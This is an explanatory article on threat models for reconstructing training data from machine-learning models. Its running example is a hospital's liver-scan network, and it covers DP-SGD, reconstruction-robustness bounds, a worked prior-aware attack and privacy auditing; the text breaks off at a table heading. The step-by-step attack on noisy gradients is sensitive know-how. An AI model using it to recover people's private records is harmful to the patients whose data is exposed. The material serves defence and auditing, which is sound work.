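# Worst-case, relaxed and realistic threat models for training-data reconstruction attacks

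## What does a threat model for a reconstruction attack specify?

A machine-learning model can retain traces of the records it was trained on, such as photographs, messages or medical scans. A reconstruction attack tries to recover one or more of those records, exactly or approximately, from the model or from the data that computers exchange while training it. A threat model lists the assumptions behind any judgement of such an attack: what the attacker can compute, control and observe, and what they knew about the data beforehand. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into three tiers: worst-case, relaxed and realistic. Other researchers use the same words for different attackers.

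Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to outline tumours in liver scans. Three people might try to reconstruct the scans. An auditor who works for the hospital holds every record in the training set, including the scan whose leakage she wants to measure. A researcher at another clinic receives the finished model as a file and has never seen any of the scans. If the hospital trained the network with a consortium of other hospitals, the third person is the operator of the server that coordinates them. He has no scans either, but he receives data from every hospital at every training step and decides what network they all train.

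What these people see depends on how training works. A network's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. For each record, the computer calculates a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on that record changes with each weight. It averages the gradients over a batch of records and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. A gradient comes from particular records and can contain a good deal of their content, whereas the final weights are the result of thousands of such moves. Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, such as the batch size, the size of each move and the number of steps.

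In federated learning, the hospitals keep their scans, compute updates from them and send only the updates to the server, which combines the updates into a shared model. The clinic researcher therefore has the weights, while the server operator has the updates and some control over the hyperparameters.

### What the attacker is after

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes several attacker goals that could all be called a "leak". In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and diagnosis, and wants a missing field. In reconstruction, the attacker wants to recover the record itself. In property inference, the attacker wants to learn about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with some sensitive characteristic,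 which doesn't directly expose any single person.

Membership inference reveals one bit, whether a record was in the training data, which is far less information than a reconstructed scan contains. Ziller and colleagues argue from this difference that membership inference has little practical relevance in medicine, since the attacker must already have the patient's image. Their claim is too strong for some datasets, such as NIST's example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis.

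In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. An attacker with a perfect membership test and a list of candidates that includes the right record could reconstruct that record by testing each candidate. Without the list, they would have to try every combination of pixels, which is infeasible. An attack on the hospital's model is therefore a choice among candidates if the attacker starts with such a list, and a search if they don't.

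Definitions of reconstruction also vary. Wen and colleagues define it as recovering the whole training set, so they give a single recovered record a low coverage score and do not consider an attack successful if it recovers only a few records accurately. In *SoK* (2022), a different survey known for its "privacy games", Salem, Cherubin and colleagues count the recovery of individual examples as reconstruction. Model inversion is often grouped with reconstruction, but it may produce only a typical member of a class, such as a plausible face for a given name, rather than an actual training image. Another branch involves no model. In *SoK* (2026), a study of synthetic tables, attackers see only artificial records that a generator produced from the real ones.

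### Differential privacy and one step of DP-SGD

The mathematical guarantees against reconstruction rest mostly on differential privacy, a limit on how much one record can change what an algorithm puts out. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, define it over adjacent datasets D and D′, which are identical except that one record is present in one and absent from the other. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

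Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

For the hospital, S might be all the versions of the model that would lead the auditor to conclude "this scan was used". Suppose training without the scan produces a model in S 1% of the time. At ε = 1, training with the scan does so at most about 2.7% of the time, plus δ. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on this S. It still limits outcomes rarer than about one in 3,000, which matters because guessing an unknown scan correctly is a very rare outcome. The δ term adds slack to the bound. NIST interprets it as the probability that information leaks by accident, and Abadi and colleagues would keep it below one divided by the number of records.

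The definition of differential privacy doesn't mention an attacker. Its inequality covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record and every set of outputs, so it holds whatever an attacker knows and however long they compute. Abadi and colleagues still had a strong attacker in mind, one who has the model's parameters, knows the training procedure completely, and may control some or even all of the other records. Salem and colleagues restate the definition as a game in which the attacker picks two datasets that differ in one record, a challenger trains a model on one of them, and the attacker guesses which. This is membership inference with every advantage given to the attacker, so a guarantee that holds in this game also holds against weaker attackers.

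The definition also leaves open what counts as a record. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Its training mixture could include one document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately, so the guarantee for a whole document is weaker than the one for a sequence. The medical study has the same problem, because its guarantee is per image and some patients contributed several images to one of the datasets.

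DP-SGD, which NIST describes as the most widely used differentially private algorithm for training models, changes ordinary training in two places. Each step starts with a random draw, in which every record enters the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The computer calculates a separate gradient g for each drawn record and clips it, replacing g with

g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C),

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the clipping norm. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 passes unchanged. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients and adds to each coordinate of the sum an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC. Finally it divides by the expected batch size and moves the weights against the result.

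Clipping makes the noise meaningful because adding or removing one scan can then shift the sum by at most C, however unusual the scan. At σ = 1, the typical noise along the direction of that shift is as large as the largest possible shift, and at σ = 10 it is ten times as large. With σ = 0 and no limit on C, the procedure reduces to ordinary training, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out. The choice of C matters more for learning than for the guarantee, because the noise grows in proportion to C, so C cancels in the ratio of the largest shift to the noise. Lowering C reduces the noise but discards more information from large gradients.

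The remaining settings are tied together by a formula that Abadi and colleagues proved. For T steps, and for ε that is not too large relative to q²T, it is enough to choose

σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

with c a constant. Doubling the sampling rate doubles the noise needed for a given ε, and so does quadrupling the number of steps, because each use of a record gives the attacker another look at it. In practice people run the calculation backwards. They fix the ε and δ they want, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and solve for σ, as *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) describes.

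Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. Their method of adding up the privacy loss gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training run. ε is a proven upper limit, so a better proof can lower it without changing what an attacker sees.

The square-root formula also applies only to runs with many passes over the data and σ of roughly 1 or more, according to *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026). At lower σ, the noise needed for a fixed ε changes only slowly with batch size. Large models fall in this lower range. VaultGemma reached ε = 2.0 with σ of about 0.61 over 100,000 steps, even though its batches held about 518,000 sequences. Its 13 trillion tokens would fill about 13 billion sequences, so each step used roughly one in 25,000 of them.

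Hospital datasets are small, so protecting a patient at the same ε takes more noise. In the medical study's attack settings, reaching ε = 1 required noise of σ = 0.67 on a dataset of 1.3 million images and σ = 9.97 on a dataset of 131 liver scans.

The privacy accounting covers every noisy gradient, so the same ε applies to the clinic researcher who gets only the final weights and to an observer who watches each noisy step, although the observer sees far more. The guarantee does not cover gradients before clipping and noise. If the consortium's hospitals send those gradients to the server and the server adds the noise, the guarantee at the stated ε protects patients against people who receive the model but not against the server operator.

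### The dimensions of a threat model

ε alone does not describe an attacker, then, and several groups have tried to list what else a description needs. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, divide the job into three roles. A crafter sets up the dataset and the target, an attacker attacks, and an evaluator decides what counts as success. Wen and colleagues use a shorter list: whether the target data were fixed throughout or arrived during training, what access the attacker has to the model, and what access to data. Put together with the privacy games, these schemes yield five things worth stating about anyone who attacks the hospital's model.

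Authors leave out the attacker's computational limits more often than any other part of a threat model. Most games in the survey by Salem and colleagues set no limit on time or memory, which simplifies proofs. A limit can matter in practice, for example when a hospital offers its model only through a website that limits the number of queries.

Control is what the attacker can change. It ranges from nothing, to adding poisoned records to the training data, to choosing the network's architecture and hyperparameters. The clinic researcher can change nothing, while the server operator is near the top of this range.

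What the attacker observes may be the model's answers, its final weights or the gradients at every step. The usual labels for these, "black-box" and "white-box", are unreliable across papers:

| What the attacker has | Salem and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Cummings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Black-box | Black-box | Query access |
| Final weights | White-box | White-box | Black-box |
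| Gradients during training | No separate level | White-box | White-box |
| Power to alter the computation during training | No separate level | No separate level | Adaptive access |

The clinic researcher with the model file is therefore a white-box attacker in two of these papers and a black-box attacker in the third. A result "against black-box attackers" may or may not cover her, depending on which definition it uses.

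The attacker's knowledge of the data needs the most care to specify. Cummings and colleagues split it into what the attacker knows about the population and what they know about this particular dataset. The clinic researcher may know from thousands of livers what a scan looks like, but know nothing about the patients in the training set. Wen and colleagues have three levels: no data, samples from a similar distribution (the attacker knows that the images show human faces) and samples from the same distribution (images of the specific person). Their scale doesn't include the auditor's level of knowledge. They mention an attack in which the attacker holds every training record but one, but set it aside because it differs so much from the common settings. Their benchmark and the worst-case literature therefore hardly overlap in what they assume the attacker knows about the data.

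In the reconstruction game in Salem and colleagues' survey, a challenger fixes all the training records except one, the target record, and draws that one from a prior. The prior is a probability distribution that represents what the attacker already believes about the target. The challenger trains the model and gives the attacker the model, the training algorithm and all the other records. The attacker then guesses the target record. In another version, the attacker can only query a language model and wins by producing any genuine training text, which the survey regards as the more realistic threat. A third version plants a made-up secret in the training text, such as a four-digit PIN, and measures how much the model helps someone guess it.

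Finally, a threat model specifies a threshold for success and a baseline to compare it with. Wen and colleagues distinguish exact reconstruction from approximate reconstruction within a stated distance. They also measure coverage, since an attack that returns the same good image a thousand times has exposed only one patient. The baseline is the chance of a correct guess from the prior alone. If a field takes the same value in every record, an attacker who fills it in correctly every time has learned nothing from the model. Salem and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the advantage, (p − G) / (1 − G), where p is the attacker's success rate and G is the baseline. An attacker who identifies a patient's sex correctly 60% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, has an advantage of 0.2. The same success rate on a four-digit PIN gives an advantage of almost 0.6, because the baseline is close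 to zero.

A threat model also specifies whose record the success rate describes. If the target is drawn at random, the rate is an average over patients, but if the attacker chooses the target, it measures the risk to the most exposed patient, perhaps someone with a very unusual scan. Salem and colleagues use "worst case" to mean that the attacker chooses the target, while the medical study uses it to describe the attacker's powers.

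Cummings and colleagues applied their scheme to a real release, the artificial records that Israel's Ministry of Health published in February 2024. The records were modelled on about 166,000 births, with ε = 9.98. One plausible attacker is a health organisation that holds complete records for its own members and wants everyone else's. Another is a chain of baby shops that knows some fields from purchases and wants others, such as how many children a customer has had. The third is a curious neighbour or journalist with no records, and Cummings and colleagues found that nobody had formally studied this attacker in relation to differential privacy. The release's designers had capped ε at 10, partly because that was in the middle of the range used in earlier deployments elsewhere. Cummings and colleagues argue that precedent from other kinds of data is weak evidence about what any of these three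 attackers could learn.

### The three tiers of the medical-imaging study

Ziller and colleagues summarise their three threat models in a table. All three attackers have the model's architecture, weights and hyperparameters. The worst-case attacker also has access to the dataset, the relaxed attacker has partial access and the realistic attacker has none. The relaxed attacker has a perfect reconstruction algorithm and the realistic attacker does not; this criterion does not apply to the worst-case attacker. The analysis is theoretical for the worst-case and relaxed models and empirical for the realistic one.

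The 2023 preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* defines all three attackers as having unlimited computing power and equal access to the model. They differ mainly in their access to the dataset. The worst-case attacker already has the target record and only needs to match it to the model, so a reconstruction algorithm would be of no use. The relaxed attacker may hold other records but lacks the target. To keep the mathematics manageable, the study gives this attacker a hypothetical tool that either returns a perfect copy of the target or fails, and the attacker only has to decide whether the returned image is really the one from the training set. The realistic attacker knows facts such as the dimensions of the images but nothing about their content, and has to reconstruct them from information the model leaks.

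In security research, relaxing an assumption means weakening it. The relaxed threat model here weakens the assumption that the attacker has the target, but the attacker is still extremely well equipped by ordinary standards. Cummings and colleagues also call one of their settings a relaxation, but their attacker has no records from the dataset, only knowledge of the population. On dataset access, their relaxed setting is therefore closer to the medical study's realistic tier than to its relaxed one.

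The label "realistic" can also mislead, because the attacker the study tests under that name is the server operator, a trusted but active participant whose instructions the hospitals follow without checking. Ziller and colleagues concede that a client could detect him with a simple check. The auditor belongs in the worst-case column. The clinic researcher fits none of the columns, because she controls none of the settings. She is weaker than the "realistic" attacker in that respect, though she may well know more about what liver scans look like.

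The columns also measure different things. For the worst-case and relaxed attackers, the study calculates upper bounds on the success of any attack. For the realistic attacker, it runs one of the strongest known attacks and counts the images recovered. Unlimited computation means little in this case, because the experiment tests only one particular algorithm. The relaxed attacker succeeds by correctly recognising a genuine reconstruction. In the realistic tier, the researchers compare the output with the originals, which the attacker does not have, and count an image as recovered if its structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two images are, exceeds 80%. A low figure in the third column may therefore reflect the attacker's limited knowledge, the limits of one algorithm or a different test of success, and readers cannot tell which from the table alone.

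## What can the worst-case attacker achieve?

Researchers gave the attacker the powers of the hospital's auditor in two steps. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, gave the attacker every training record except one. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, added a list of candidates that includes the missing record. Together, these assumptions make it possible to calculate an upper bound on the success of any attack on DP-SGD, and a fairly simple attack comes close to that bound.

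### The informed attacker

Balle and colleagues call this attacker "informed" and write the other training records as D₋. The attacker also has the released model, the training algorithm and a prior for the target record, as in the reconstruction game of Salem and colleagues.

Balle and colleagues concede that such an attacker is unrealistic. They chose it to match the strong attacker implicit in differential privacy, and because a defence against it also protects against weaker attackers. The assumption that the attacker has the weights and knows the training algorithm is easier to defend. Companies publish models online or ship them inside products that others can take apart, and security engineers have long considered keeping a method secret to be a poor safeguard.

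Without randomness in training, this attacker can almost always pick the missing record out of a few candidates. For each candidate, they train a model on D₋ plus that candidate and check whether the result matches the released weights. Any protection therefore has to come from random numbers that the attacker doesn't know. In DP-SGD, these are the added noise and the random draw of each batch.

### Reconstruction robustness

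To state what protection means against an informed attacker, Balle and colleagues defined reconstruction robustness, or ReRo. A randomised training algorithm M is (η, γ)-ReRo, for a given prior π and error function ℓ, if for every set D₋ of other records and every attack R,

Pr[ ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η ] ≤ γ, with Z drawn from π and θ drawn from M(D₋ ∪ {Z}).

Z is the target record, which is random because the attacker is unsure of it, and π describes that uncertainty. M trains on D₋ together with Z and releases θ, which can be the final weights or the whole series of noisy gradients. R is any procedure that turns θ into a guess, R(θ). The error function ℓ measures how far R(θ) is from Z, and the attack succeeds if the error is at most η. γ is the upper bound on the probability of success.

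For the liver scans, ℓ might be the average difference in pixel brightness and η might be 5% of the full range. A guarantee with γ = 0.01 would mean that no attack has more than a 1% chance of getting within 5% of the missing scan. Balle and colleagues regard the choice of ℓ and η as a policy question, which should be settled by the smallest leak that would seriously harm the person. For example, a reconstructed photograph of a car may be a breach if the number plate is readable, even if the background is wrong.

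The definition covers the worst D₋ and the best attack, but it averages over the target record and the noise. So even when γ is small, the attacker could do much better on a few unusual records, or after an unlucky draw of the noise.

The baseline success κ is the chance that the best fixed guess succeeds when the attacker ignores the model:

κ = the maximum over z₀ of Pr[ ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η ].

For algorithms with δ = 0, Balle and colleagues proved that γ is at most κ · e^ε. An attacker with almost no chance beforehand therefore still has little chance afterwards, even at an ε too large to protect against membership inference. They also proved a partial converse, that an algorithm must satisfy differential privacy if it reliably prevents exact reconstruction for every prior split between just two records. Any leeway from protecting only against reconstruction thus depends entirely on how unsure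 the attacker is beforehand.

### A list of candidates

Hayes and colleagues made the attacker's uncertainty easy to measure by giving the attacker a list of n equally likely records and the knowledge that one of them is the target. Reconstruction then means identifying the target in the list, and the baseline is κ = 1/n. Choosing correctly takes log₂ n bits of information, about 3.3 bits for ten candidates and 13.3 for 10,000.

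Membership inference is a related attack in which the attacker chooses between two options. In Balle and colleagues' version of the game, the developer adds one of two records to D₋, and the attacker must say which. An attacker who can reconstruct the target with an error below half the distance between the two records can also win this game, by naming the record closer to the reconstruction. Researchers can raise n from two to move gradually from membership inference towards attackers who know less about the target.

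Hayes and colleagues also let the attacker see every noisy gradient, a large advantage over seeing only the finished weights. The resulting attacker is the worst-case attacker of the medical-imaging study. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with that study, describes the task as record matching.

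### Deriving the ceiling

The argument treats each candidate as a membership test. Suppose first that the hospital trains on D₋ without any candidate. The output then contains no information about which candidate is the target, so any guess the attacker makes matches a randomly drawn target with probability at most κ. Here κ is a false-positive rate, which limits how often, on average, the attacker points to a candidate that the hospital didn't use.

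Now suppose the hospital adds candidate z to the training data. The attacker will point to z more often, and the trade-off function f limits how much more. A test with false-positive rate α misses at least a fraction f(α) of true cases, so it detects z with probability at most 1 − f(α). The attacker may have a higher false-positive rate for some candidates than for others, but the average is still at most κ. Since 1 − f is a concave curve, an uneven spread can't raise the average rate of detection above the value at κ. Hence

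γ = 1 − f(κ).

Kaissis and colleagues point out that the reconstruction bound uses the trade-off function at a single point, whereas a guarantee against membership inference has to hold at every false-positive rate. Preventing reconstruction at a given κ therefore takes less noise than preventing membership inference.

For DP-SGD the curve has a simple form if every step uses every record (full-batch training, or a sampling rate of 1). At each step the attacker calculates the clipped gradients of all the records in D₋ and subtracts them from the noisy sum. This leaves the target's clipped gradient, of length at most C, plus noise with standard deviation σC in each direction. The attacker measures this remainder along the direction of a candidate's gradient, in units of C. Its mean is 0 if there is only noise and at most 1 if the candidate is in the data, and its standard deviation is σ in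 both cases. Over T steps, the means of the summed measurements move at most T apart, while the standard deviation grows to only σ√T. The attacker therefore has to distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most √T/σ standard deviations apart.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The attacker sets the cut-off so that noise alone exceeds it with probability κ, and the chance that the true target exceeds it is

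γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ).

With σ = 1 and ten candidates, κ is 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(κ) is −1.28. One step adds 1, so the ceiling is Φ(−0.28), or 38.9%. Ten steps add √10, or 3.16, which raises the ceiling to Φ(1.88), or 97.0%. With 100,000 candidates, κ is 0.00001 and Φ⁻¹(κ) is −4.26, so the ceiling after one step is only 0.055%, or about one in 1,800.

| Candidates | Baseline κ | Ceiling after 1 step | Ceiling after 10 steps |
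|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 38.9% | 97.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 28.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.055% | 13.5% |

A single step can make the attacker with 100,000 candidates 55 times as likely to succeed, compared with only about four times for the attacker with ten. The long list still protects the patient far better because the attacker's baseline chance of success is so low. The hospital can also use the formula to choose how much noise to add. To hold the ceiling at 20% over 100 full-batch steps, it needs σ of about 22.7 against ten candidates but only about 3.5 against 10,000.

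The formula doesn't depend on the network's architecture or the attacker's computing time. The ceiling therefore holds even if the worst-case attacker chooses the network and its starting weights and computes for as long as they like, provided someone else does the clipping and adds the noise correctly.

### Looser and tighter bounds

Often a developer publishes only ε and δ. Kaissis and colleagues give a bound for that situation,

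γ = min(e^ε · κ + δ, 1).

The bound based on ε is much looser when the attacker has a short list of candidates. One full-batch step at σ = 1 gives an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so e^ε is about 80. For ten candidates, the bound is then 100%, which is uninformative, while the exact maximum is 38.9%. For 100,000 candidates, it is about 0.08%, not far from the exact 0.055%. After ten steps, ε is about 18 and the bound is 100% for both lists.

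Published guarantees lose precision in the same way. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that 1 − f(κ) also limits attribute inference and re-identification, as long as κ is the baseline for the attack in question. They applied this limit to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. For the same noise in the data, a standard analysis allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points over their baseline, a more careful analysis using Rényi differential privacy allows 73, and the trade-off function allows 52.

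If batches are random samples, the trade-off function has no simple formula. Hayes and colleagues estimate it by simulation, usually with a million random draws. Their method averages only a fraction κ of the draws, which is ten out of a million when there are 100,000 candidates. Kaissis and colleagues replace the simulation with a series approximation that takes about a second and a half, though they warn that an approximation isn't automatically a valid upper bound.

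Even 1 − f(κ) leaves some room for improvement. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, derive a tighter ceiling for algorithms with δ = 0,

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ).

At ε = 1 and with ten candidates, this gives 23.2%, compared with 27.2% from κ · e^ε. Their method can also use the prior probability of the attacker's actual guess, whereas ReRo takes κ from the most likely record in the prior. ReRo's choice is pessimistic for data such as passwords, where a few very common choices set the baseline for everyone.

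### An attack that nearly meets the bound

An upper bound might be far above anything an attacker could achieve, so Hayes and colleagues built what they call the prior-aware attack. At each training step, the attacker:

1. subtracts the clipped gradients of the known records from the noisy gradient;
2. calculates the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced at the current weights;
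3. takes the inner product of each candidate's gradient with the remainder, which is large when the two point the same way.

After the last step, the attacker adds up each candidate's scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. If clipping has shortened every gradient to length C, the true target scores C² per step on average, and a candidate whose gradient is at right angles to the target's averages zero. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of σC². After T steps, the target's average lead over such a candidate is TC², while the noise in each total has a standard deviation of only √T·σC². The ratio of lead to noise is again √T/σ, which is why the attack can come so close to the ceiling.

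The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier already trained on a much larger collection and retrained its last layer on 500 photographs in 100 full-batch steps. The attacker had ten candidates, and the researchers repeated the attack 10,000 times at each setting.

At ε = 1, 10 and 100, the attack's success rate was very close to the upper bound, which is about 16%, 76% and nearly 100% by the Gaussian formula. The corresponding classifiers were 61.9%, 89.1% and 91.3% accurate, compared with 93.9% without privacy protection. The older bound that Balle and colleagues derived using Rényi differential privacy was already 100% at ε = 10.

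An ε of 10, which many developers treat as acceptable, lowered this classifier's accuracy by about five points and still let an attacker with ten candidates find the right one roughly three times in four. The same noise would limit an attacker with 10,000 candidates to a success rate of about 4%.

Hayes and colleagues then varied the length of the list from two to 2,048, using a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Both the attack's success and the bound fell as the list grew. The gap between them widened with more candidates and larger ε, but the bound stayed fairly tight when ε was below 10 and the list had up to about 1,000 candidates.

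Part of the gap comes from the geometry of the candidates' gradients. The bound allows each candidate its own best test, but a real attacker has to name a single candidate, and when the tests for several are positive at once, at most one can be right. With two candidates whose gradients point in opposite directions, the tests are never both positive, so the attack reaches the bound, which is 84.1% after one step at σ = 1. If the two gradients are at right angles, the best possible attack succeeds only 76.0% of the time.

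Hayes and colleagues also tested two assumptions behind the attack. In one experiment, they no longer let the attacker subtract the known gradients. This made little difference with four other records in the training set, but with 128 the attack did no better than guessing. The attack therefore depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge of D₋. In the other experiment, they made the network a hundred times larger, which changed almost nothing.

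In the other, they raised the clipping norm from 0.1 to 1, so that many gradients were too short to be clipped. The attack's success then fell further below the bound. The noise is scaled to the longest gradient that clipping permits, so a record with a short gradient is better hidden than the guarantee implies. Hayes and colleagues conjecture that this extra protection is real and not a weakness of their attack. It won't help the patient with a very unusual scan if the network keeps getting that scan wrong, because the scan's gradient then stays long.

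### Why ε alone does not fix the risk

The full-batch formula contains σ and T but not ε. Hayes and colleagues held ε at 4 and varied the sampling rate from 0.01 to 0.99, adjusting σ each time to keep the same guarantee. With δ = 10⁻⁵, 100 steps and ten candidates, the upper bound rose from about 0.20 to about 0.35.

Real attacks followed the same pattern. The researchers had to adapt their attack for small batches, because the target is missing from most steps and its score in those steps is only noise. The adapted attack keeps only each candidate's k highest scores, where k is the number of steps in which the target probably took part. Its success rose from about 0.15 to about 0.32 over the same range. Two hospitals could therefore publish the same privacy guarantee but expose their patients to quite different risks of reconstruction.

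Kaissis and colleagues use the trade-off function to explain the discrepancy. A single pair of ε and δ fixes the curve at only one point, so two training runs that share the pair can still differ elsewhere, including at the false-positive rate of 0.1 that matters for ten candidates. But when they used 10,000 steps instead of 100, the curves for sampling rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 coincided, and so did the ceilings. The variation is therefore largest in short training runs, or when each record appears in very few steps.

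In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) reach a similar conclusion by another route. They use only the sampling rates and noise multipliers to calculate how many bits about a record DP-SGD can reveal, and note that equal ε and δ do not imply equal leakage. They also ran the prior-aware attack on one full-batch step and on 100 steps with a sampling rate of 0.02, with the same calculated leakage in both cases. The sampled run was harder to exploit because the attacker couldn't tell which steps included the target. Calculating the maximum leakage for a particular model requires σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, which often go unreported.

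### Why attack a model if you already have the record?

An obvious objection is that an attacker whose list contains the target record already has it, so there is nothing left to reconstruct. The auditor learns nothing about the liver scan that she couldn't learn by opening the file.

Hayes and colleagues reply that the list can come from side knowledge. Suppose a training photograph shows a car, and the attacker wants the four digits on its licence plate. They can write down all 10,000 combinations without having seen the plate, but they don't know which one is correct. A model that helps them choose has therefore revealed something private.

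This reply is convincing when anyone can list the possible values, as with a PIN, a diagnosis code or a missing field in a medical record. *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) relies on the same idea for models trained on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for a text or an image. Its attacker uses side information to narrow the target to m plausible records, works out which model each would have produced, and picks the record whose model is closest to the noisy one released.

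The reply is weaker for a whole liver scan, because nobody can write down every possible scan. A list that includes the right one almost certainly came from an archive that already holds it. Even the licence-plate attacker needs the rest of the photograph to calculate the gradient for each combination of digits. In medical imaging, the list is best understood as a way to obtain a safe upper limit and as a practical tool for auditors, who do have the records.

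Side knowledge also makes κ difficult to choose. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing ReRo bounds ignore what an attacker knows about the particular target, such as the colour of the car or a patient's age. In its experiments, attackers given this kind of information exceeded the supposed ceiling on success rates, because the baseline had been calculated for an attacker who knew less. If side knowledge cuts the candidates from 100,000 to ten, the attacker moves from the last row of the table to the second, and the ceiling after one step rises from 0.055% to 38.9%.

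Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose a different measure, which subtracts the success an attacker would have had if the target had never been in the data. Kulynych and colleagues keep the baseline but suggest tying it to a specific attacker. If the attacker wants to learn a patient's HIV status, the baseline could be the share of the whole population with HIV or, if the attacker has looked the patient up, the share among people of the patient's age and background. They warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by choosing too low a baseline.

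## Why do privacy audits assume the worst-case attacker?

The upper bounds on reconstruction hold only if the training code clips every gradient and adds noise exactly as the proofs assume. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues warn in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) that errors in this code are common and hard to detect. The hospital therefore needs both a proven limit on how much its training procedure can leak and a test of whether the code stays within that limit.

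A privacy audit attacks the training procedure and converts the attack's success into a lower bound on ε. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes two uses for this bound. If it is close to the proven upper bound, a better proof could lower the upper bound only slightly. If it exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake. Proofs and audits both tend to assume the worst-case attacker, but for different reasons.

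### Why proofs assume the strongest attacker

A limit on the worst-case attacker's success also applies to weaker attackers, such as the clinic researcher, because the worst-case attacker could ignore its extra advantages and use the same attack they do.

The limit also holds if circumstances change, which matters because the hospital can't recall a model file once other people have copied it. Suppose the clinic researcher knows nothing about the patients today, but next year someone leaks most of the hospital's scan archive. A guarantee that relied on her ignorance would no longer hold, but differential privacy already assumes she has the other records. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, because anything she calculates from a differentially private output has the same ε and δ.

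Guarantees also combine predictably when the hospital publishes more than once. The distance between the attacker's two bell curves, μ, was √T/σ for full-batch training. For two releases, Nasr and colleagues give the combined distance as μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Two models trained on the same scans, each with μ = 1, have a combined μ of about 1.41, which raises the maximum success rate for an attacker with ten candidates from 39% to 55%.

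Some of the worst-case attacker's powers reflect the limits of known proofs. The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes the attacker can see the model after every step and insert their own gradients, although most developers publish only the final model. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song et al., 2021) explains that the proof assumes these powers because nobody knew how to get a better bound for deep networks by assuming a weaker attacker.

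### One audit, step by step

Audits need a strong attacker because when an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the model is safe or the attack was poor. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that language models trained with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice, even though such a large ε guarantees almost no privacy.

Most audits use membership inference, even when the main worry is reconstruction. As *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out, the attacker then has to get only one bit right, so leakage is easier to detect. The hospital's auditor might proceed as follows:

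1. She chooses a canary, which is a record planted for the test. It could be a scan with a deliberately wrong label or, if she can alter the training code, a made-up gradient.
2. She trains the model many times with the canary and many times without it, using fresh random noise each time.
3. She calculates each model's loss on the canary and guesses "included" if the loss is below a cut-off.
4. She counts the false positives and false negatives.
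5. She replaces both error rates, FP and FN, with the highest values that are plausible given the number of trials, usually at 95% confidence, and calculates

ε ≥ max( ln((1 − δ − FP) / FN), ln((1 − δ − FN) / FP) ).

The formula comes from rearranging the definition of differential privacy. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a paper on auditing privacy software, the definition limits an attacker's true-positive rate to e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. An attacker who exceeds this limit at the claimed ε has disproved the claim.

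Step 5 makes a large difference. In one experiment with ε = 4, Nasr and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2% over 1,000 trials. Those rates alone imply an ε of about 2.1, but they are based on a handful of cases, so the lower bound after allowing for sampling error was only 0.31. Even an attacker who guessed correctly in all 1,000 trials could not prove an ε above 5.60, and proving an ε of 8 would take about 11,000 perfect trials. The experiments with this attack alone used 3,000 GPU hours.

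### The 2021 ladder of attackers

That experiment used the weakest of six attackers that Nasr and colleagues built to find out which powers matter most. The Purchase dataset in the table contains shopping records.

| Attacker | What they see | What they insert or control | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
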